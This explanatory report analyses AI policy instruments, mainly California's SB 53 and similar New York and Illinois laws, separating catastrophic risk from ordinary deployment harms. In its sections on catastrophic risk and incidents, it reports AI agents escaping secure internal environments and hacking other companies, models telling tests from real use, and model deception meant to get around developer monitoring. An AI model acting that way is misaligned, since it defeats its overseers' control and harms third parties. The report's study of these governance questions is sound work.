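# Which AI policy instruments address catastrophic risk and which address ordinary deployment harms

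## Two kinds of risk and the instruments governments use

Policy instruments are the means governments use to change behaviour, in this case how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Governments can write technical standards, require licences, attach conditions to what they buy, pay for research, let injured people sue, or oblige companies to publish their safety tests.

Laws grouped under the label "AI regulation" address very different harms. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 US state AI bills introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The press describes both Colorado's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as landmark AI laws, but Colorado's covers software that discriminates when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan, while California's covers models that could help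 someone build a biological weapon or that escape their developer's control.

California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large harm from one event or chain of events. Colorado's law addresses deployment harm, which is harm to identifiable people from the everyday use of an AI system, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy or injury through a chatbot. A developer is a company that trains a model, and a deployer is anyone who uses the model in a product or a decision. One company can be both.

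### Catastrophic risk

Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) into three groups. The first is misuse, which covers scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The second is malfunction, which covers both unreliability, such as invented facts or faulty code, and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The third is the systemic effects of wide use across society, namely job losses and people relying on AI until their own judgement weakens.

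Only part of that list is catastrophic. A scam or a piece of bad medical advice usually hurts one person at a time. Weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control are clearer candidates for catastrophe, though the evidence on them is uneven. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, which they defined strictly as having no clear path to regaining control. That judgement now looks dated. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to *California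 takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

A statute needs a sharper line than a scientific survey. California's, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, must contribute materially to the harm, and it must do so in one of three ways:

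- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute leaves out risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. On a plain reading, its wording on human oversight also excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal steers a model step by step, however large the damage.

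California's threshold of 50 people is a political choice, and an earlier State Assembly bill analysis put it at more than 100. Academic thresholds can be tens of thousands of times higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global order as examples of the scale.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term systemic risk, which it defines without a casualty figure. The term has a different meaning here from the systemic effects in the scientific report. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights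 or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into products that others build on it. To identify the models, both laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. The preamble to the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. A model that discriminates against millions of people could therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU's definition without posing a catastrophic risk under California's.

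### Deployment harms

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the harms from using AI into six categories. Five of them consist mostly of deployment harms or of slow social change:

- false or misleading content, such as faked campaign images;
- bias in automated decisions, for example in the risk scores that US judges consult at sentencing;
- loss of privacy, as when the company Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of images it took from the internet;
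- economic loss through automation;
- psychological harm, including the teenage suicides to which, in several lawsuits, families say chatbots contributed.

The sixth category, security threats, runs all the way from a fraudulent email to a nuclear weapon.

The categories overlap, as Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy, overcharge people and disadvantage a racial group all at once. For any deployment harm, one victim is enough to make a case. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of a single person, as well as a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

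Cybercrime can be an ordinary harm or a catastrophic risk. The same skill lets a model find a weakness in a small firm's website, a hospital network or a payment system. Under California's definition, a model that steals by deception while unsupervised creates a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could cost more than $1 billion. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not count unless a court treated them as one incident. The same manipulation techniques can also cheat one pensioner or sway an election, but only swaying an election would concern people worried about catastrophe.

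### Six instruments

- A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report something and leaves others to act on it. Nutrition labels work this way. In AI the thing disclosed may be an accident, or the developer's safety framework, a document that says how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them.
- Standards spell out how to do something properly, such as how to insulate an electric cable or how to test a hiring tool for bias. Industry bodies write many of them. They are usually voluntary until a law or a contract makes them compulsory.
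- Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. Nuclear power stations and aircraft need permission of this kind, and *Mapping AI Policy* likens to them a proposal for licences for very large AI training runs. Pre-release review, in which a government tests or approves a model before the developer makes it available, is a close relative.
- Procurement is government purchasing. In 1993 President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power, which gave manufacturers a very large customer to satisfy. A purchase condition binds only companies that want the sale.
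- Funding pays for things that companies have little reason to supply, as governments pay for weather forecasts and flood warnings. In AI it can buy public testing laboratories and safety research. It forbids nothing.
- Liability lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the damage, as a driver can from the maker of a car with faulty brakes. The payment comes after the harm, but the prospect of it may make a company careful beforehand.

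### Why the tools differ

An employer's hiring software makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. If it treats women worse than men, a regulator can gather complaints, compare results and correct the rule. The advantage of responding after harm occurs, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, is that society learns from cases. The deployer is often the right party to regulate because it knows what the system is for. For example, whether a fake image is satire or fraud depends on who posts it and where, which the developer of the image generator cannot see.

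These harms can be observed, but sometimes only if someone looks for them. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that platforms often hold the only data that could show psychological harm, such as the time a user spends on a device, and that some losses are too small for any one person to sue over.

There is no such run of cases for catastrophic harms. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may act after the damage is done. Prevention is worth more when harm is fast or irreversible, and the harm from a mass-casualty weapon is both. Prevention may also have to begin before a model is released. The agents that broke into other companies did so during internal use, when a developer uses its own model inside the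 company, so a duty that starts at release would have come too late.

The threat of damages deters a developer less when the harm exceeds what it could ever pay. California's statute counts a developer as "large" once its yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $500 million, which is half the $1 billion in property damage at which catastrophic risk begins. A company near that revenue threshold could not pay for such a disaster out of a year's sales.

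Prevention is still difficult because officials must predict harms in a technology with countless uses, and their main evidence is testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. A regulator relying on such a test could then license a dangerous model. Partly for reasons like this, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, for example by repairing software or speeding up vaccines. This work mostly calls for public funding, and it still helps when the danger comes from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and which no authority can recall.

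### The dispute over the division

Some researchers think the division between catastrophic risk and ordinary harm is misleading. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the most developed version of this argument, about risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. These risks are usually pictured as "decisive", meaning that one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically the act of a superhuman system. The paper adds an "accumulative" path, in which disinformation, surveillance, job losses and security failures weaken institutions and trust until society collapses after a modest shock it would once have survived. If this is right, ordinary harms are the early stages of a catastrophe, and a legal definition that requires a single incident, like California's, cannot cover them.

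This seems a fair criticism of the single-incident test, but it is less clear what a legislator should do about it. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, and without them nobody can say when accumulated ordinary harms have become dangerous. Kasirzadeh also grants that the usual distinction, by scope and severity, is "pragmatically insightful". If small harms do add up, the natural response is to enforce the rules on bias, fraud and privacy better, which takes the same tools as before.

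A second complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from people whom AI is hurting now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalizes this argument and questions its causal steps. For instance, the release of ChatGPT explains the rush of investment more simply than talk of extinction does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about current harms. This is evidence against distraction in individuals, but ministries and funders have fixed budgets and may behave differently.

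Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, also found only fragile links between them. This separation is not necessarily harmful, since a paper on fair credit scoring does not need to discuss pathogens. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including transparency and weak governance. A disclosure duty could serve both fields.

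Probably the best reply comes from Curl and Rozenshtein, who argue that the more exactly lawmakers can identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the better their law is likely to work. A single all-purpose "AI bill" would leave both vague. On this view, the division separates legal duties without ranking the harms, and one model can be subject to both kinds of duty.

### Five questions

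What a policy instrument can do depends on five things: whom it binds, what triggers the duty, when it applies, what powers the authority has, and who checks compliance. The approval of new drugs in the United States illustrates all five.

| Question | Drug approval |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | The company that wants to sell the drug |
| What triggers the duty | A plan to try the drug on people, and later a plan to sell it |
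| When it acts | Before the first human trial, again before sale, and afterwards through reports of side effects |
| What the authority can do | The Food and Drug Administration can halt a trial, refuse approval, demand a warning on the label or withdraw the drug |
| Who checks | The company runs the trials; the agency's scientists review the data and its inspectors visit the sites |

AI is only partly comparable to drugs. Drug trials test whether a drug treats the particular condition for which a company seeks approval, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. *Mapping AI Policy* compares such a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine around it. Requiring approval only before release may also be too late for AI, because an unreleased model with an internet connection might harm people outside the company, whereas an untested compound in a laboratory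 freezer does not.

The last question matters most. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the size of the penalty. They also note that outsiders can easily see whether a company submitted a model for review, but not whether its internal practice matches its public promises. Large fines may therefore do little to make companies keep promises that outsiders cannot check.

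## California's disclosure law for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the biggest AI developers publish safety promises and penalises them for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's client note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first US law on the safety of frontier models. It works almost entirely by disclosure. State officials do not test models under the law and cannot use it to delay or stop a release.

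### The bill Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought penalties in proportion to the cost of training the model.

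Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He turned instead to a group of academics, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

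SB 53 grew out of that advice. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no rule against releasing a dangerous model. In a July 2025 bill analysis, California Assembly staff (2025) called it "light-touch" and noted that it set no specific standards for companies' safety plans. Lobbying also explains some of the retreat. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill under pressure from the technology industry, trading away safety and liability provisions. But the final act is stricter than the July draft in at least one way, as it has a lower casualty threshold for catastrophic risk.

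Oddly, SB 53 kept the feature that Newsom had criticised. It still picks out models by size.

### Whom the law binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change to the model.

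The statute does not mention the computing used to generate training data. This omission matters for distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model that it never releases, and 2 × 10^25 on a small model that learns from it. On a plain reading, the large model is a frontier model and the small one is not, even though the public uses only the small one. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points out that distillation and synthetic training data can use a lot of computing and improve a model considerably, yet current rules often do not count them.

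A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties can begin before the model exists. Most of the demanding duties fall only on "large frontier developers". The $500 million revenue test for that category includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company counts as large. The act places no duties on deployers, such as a bank that builds a frontier model into its customer service.

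### What developers must disclose

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including how it decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. Another of the ten is internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

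The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, but does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A company that rarely uses outside assessors would seem to comply by saying so. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a materially changed version and a justification, so a company could drop a commitment and explain why almost a month later.

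When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the document in which developers usually describe a new model, can serve as the report. The report can be published at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before release.

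Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose.

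All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The act also protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees". A frontier developer may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly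 updates to the person who made the report.

However, the act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to see something alarming may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. "Illusion" is perhaps too strong, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report a breach of the law. But an AI system can be very dangerous without breaking any law, and an engineer who reported such a danger would need the new protection.

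Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

### Models below the threshold

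In December 2026 it became clear that many leading models fall outside the act. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and SB 53 does not require them to publish the figures or send them to the state. People outside the companies have therefore had to guess which models the law covers, and they seem to have guessed wrong about Claude.

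Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have passed 10^26. That is an outsider's inference. If it is right, Anthropic has some models inside the law and some outside it, with these results:

| Duty | Who owes it | For a model under 10^26 |
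|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The framework need not cover the model |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Lapses |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Lapse |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Voluntary; the act only "encourages" them |
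| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Does not cover claims about that model's own risks |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Continues |

Whistleblower protection applies even to risks from smaller models, because that part of the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to general-purpose models of any size. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so a company that has never started a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations has none of the six duties, however capable its models are.

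Companies disclose some information without being required to. Before California required safety frameworks, twelve companies had published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also publishes figures that SB 53 does not require, on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing. The company says it will also give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk staff have. Anthropic does not appear to be using the gap in the law to hide information, but a company can withdraw a voluntary disclosure when it becomes awkward. The legislature passed SB 53 partly because it found voluntary reporting inconsistent.

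A company might also accidentally extend its legal obligations to small models by writing its framework to cover all its models. The act penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the attorney general could argue that breaking the framework is a violation even when the model is small. The company could reply that the act defines such a framework in terms of catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. It is unclear which argument a court would prefer.

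The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so the lower threshold would probably affect it more than them. A new law need not burden small firms much, because the revenue threshold would still exempt them from the most demanding duties.

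But a lower number would also go out of date. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset a little over three years of that decline. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use such thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer testing, and that they update the thresholds and add other measures.

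The other measures have problems too. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It can help forecast how capable a model will be, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53's compute count includes. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can predict fairly easily whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify while the compute figures stay secret. Outsiders can run capability tests on a released model, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Any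 change to the definitions would require a new law. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks.

### The 2026 escapes and the definition of an incident

The best known of the 2026 escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic is an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An ordinary reader would surely call this a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

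- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

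The legislature narrowed some of these categories to events that cause actual harm, which excludes most of what happened. The agents attacked other companies' systems, but the published accounts describe no injuries, so the categories that require a death or an injury do not apply. To qualify as a realised catastrophic risk, the attacks would have to reach the act's casualty or damage threshold, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

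An escape is likely to be reportable only as deception, and a developer could contest that description. An agent that exploits a weak spot in its container has not necessarily deceived anyone, though the case is stronger if it hid what it was doing from the developer's monitoring. A company might invoke the exception for tests by saying that it was testing the agent's hacking skills when the escape happened, but a test of hacking is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. The developer would also have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Much of the judgement about whether to report an escape therefore lies with the company that let it happen.

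The definition also undermines the 24-hour rule. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it has caused death or injury, so in that category the duty to warn of imminent danger begins after someone has been hurt. Only the deception category clearly allows a warning before anyone is harmed.

None of this applies to a model below the 10^26 threshold. McCandlish said the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That may well be true, but the model was OpenAI's, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

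### The first year

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the public nuisance claim, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a community. No court has ruled on these allegations.

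A public nuisance claim has no compute threshold, and SB 53 permits such a claim because its duties add to other law and do not limit existing remedies. The state may also recover more under the older law, since SB 53 penalties would have totaled at most $80 million if each of the 80 incidents in the suit had been a single violation. The first big enforcement case over loss of control can therefore proceed without SB 53's definitions, although the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk overlaps with the suit's deception claim.

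Any submissions the Office of Emergency Services received in 2026 are confidential because the act exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. Beginning in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the cases combined and the names removed. Until then, there is little basis for judging whether the law's confidential reporting has worked.

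On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the most detailed review of the law so far. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step". They say California still has to build up the capacity to evaluate models and check companies' assessments, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

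The group was not entirely disinterested. One member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the academics who first proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The group's sympathy for the law is therefore unsurprising, but its complaint about incident reporting carries more weight because it comes from people who favor the law.

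### Evidence for later rules, or limits that companies choose

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law mainly as a way to produce evidence, which eases the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the results, so that officials can learn what goes wrong and write better rules. Besides the report on incidents, SB 53 requires yearly reports on what whistleblowers have said and on whether the law's definitions still fit. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

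This argument has some merit. A legislature writing detailed rules for containing AI agents in 2024 would have been guessing, and a few years of incident reports might show, for example, that most escapes begin during internal testing. But legislators can learn from the reports only what companies are required to include. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from. SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses, and the escapes of 2026 were the kind of near miss that legislators could have learned from.

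Secrecy limits the evidence further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a good reason. The assessment was voluntary and separate from SB 53, but the act also lets companies redact trade secrets, and they will probably be at least as careful in public documents.

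Sources also disagree about whether the law lets officials verify what companies claim. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports ARI's view. Officials review the reports that companies send, but the act gives them no right to inspect a laboratory, order a test or appoint an auditor. The attorney general can demand documents, but Bonta's demand to OpenAI came after the hack of Hugging Face.

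The law lets companies set their own limits, and it may reward lax ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop using a model internally as soon as it can break out of a test environment, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep using such a model, the first has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied. A cautious company lawyer would recommend the second wording. But a weak framework can hurt a developer's reputation, since customers and staff can read it too, and a $1 million penalty is small enough that a developer might not bother to weaken its framework. If a developer does weaken it, the state has no minimum standard to enforce instead.

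Automated AI research, the last item on the Carnegie list, would strain the law more than anything that happened in 2026. Most of the relevant activity would take place inside the company, and for internal activity the public gets no transparency report and the state gets a summary every three months. If AI begins to improve AI quickly, a lot could change between summaries.

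## State laws that add outside checks and shutdown powers

New York and Illinois copied most of California's disclosure law and added provisions it lacks. New York set up an office to oversee frontier developers and made the developers pay for it. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. California passed two laws in 2026 to organise and supervise AI auditors, though neither requires frontier developers to hire one. In November, the state's government proposed compulsory testing and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

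### New York's register

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophic risk, frontier models and critical safety incidents almost exactly as California does, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

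New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. New York also gives officials some say in how often a developer summarises the risks of using its models internally, while California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule.

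Registration is the bigger novelty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Although this resembles a licence, the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a company with a reckless safety plan could complete it as easily as a careful one. The act lets the office prescribe the statement's contents, so it can ask for more.

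The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not say what action companies face if they fail to register. Governor Kathy Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review safety frameworks. The centre could become a real outside check, but the act's transparency and reporting sections do not require developers to let it into their laboratories, so it may have to work with released models and whatever companies volunteer.

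The act also has a geographical gap, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. On a plain reading, a model that a San Francisco company uses only in its Californian offices falls outside the act until release, even though the escapes of 2026 happened during internal use.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

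The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis that surveys other states' laws, gives the most detailed account of the audits. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to do their work. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and handling of conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can obtain the report, while the public gets a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. An early draft of SB 53 contained a similar audit clause, but California's legislators removed it.

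| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main addition | | Registration and an office that developers fund | Annual outside audit |

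Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification, though the auditor mostly verifies that a company keeps its own promises. If a framework commits the developer to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, an auditor can find out whether staff skipped a test. An auditor can check much less if the framework only commits the developer to "consider appropriate measures", because holding a meeting could satisfy that promise. Illinois therefore deals with California's problem of unchecked promises, but companies can still make weak ones.

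### California's registry and its verifiers

California is building up auditors before requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed two bills to do this, AB 1405 and SB 813, and then ordered agencies to speed up implementation of both, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses the April 2025 version, which legislators later amended. In that version, anyone who wanted to perform an audit required by state law first had to enrol, pay a fee to cover the register's costs and submit a description of their procedures for publication. Enrolment required no examination. Auditors could have no financial interest in the audited company beyond the audit fee, could not take a job there for 12 months afterwards,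 and could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The same version bound auditors to confidentiality, with exceptions such as subpoenas and official inquiries. An auditor who found something alarming could answer officials' questions but had no general right to approach them first. This rule is tolerable for ordinary defects, which the company can fix after reading the audit, but poor for a model that might be about to break out of its test environment.

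SB 813 deals with what auditors measure. The June 2026 version would have a state commission, with members from business, academia, civil society and labour, write two kinds of standard and review them at least once a year. A "minimum compliance standard" would show whether a system meets state law, and an "advanced safety standard" whether it substantially exceeds the legal minimum. Auditors with proven expertise could become "independent verification organisations", which would assess systems against the advanced standards.

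The scheme is voluntary for frontier developers. Failing to meet one of the commission's standards does not by itself make a company liable, and SB 53 requires no audits to which the register would apply. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to take part by having courts presume that they were not liable for harm caused by a model that a state-approved body had certified. The June 2026 version does not include this presumption. That is probably for the best, because a certificate based on weak tests could have shielded a developer from liability to people it injured. But without the presumption, developers have little reason to volunteer beyond their reputation and their customers' wishes.

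Both bills cover more than catastrophic risk. The commission could write one standard for companion chatbots and another for models that can provide dangerous information about pathogens. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have expertise in every field where people use AI. The bill provides for working groups, and the committee suggested that these groups draft the individual standards. That seems sensible if the state pays for enough staff.

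### The November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. It has no legal force, and its main proposals need new legislation:

- **Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies. The SB 813 commission can draft standards, but a statute would have to make them compulsory.
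- **Independent testing.** Companies would have to submit to outside testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The two auditor laws help supply the testers, without the obligation.
- **Emergency shutdown.** Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order them to do so immediately.
- **A cap on recursive self-improvement.** The state could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

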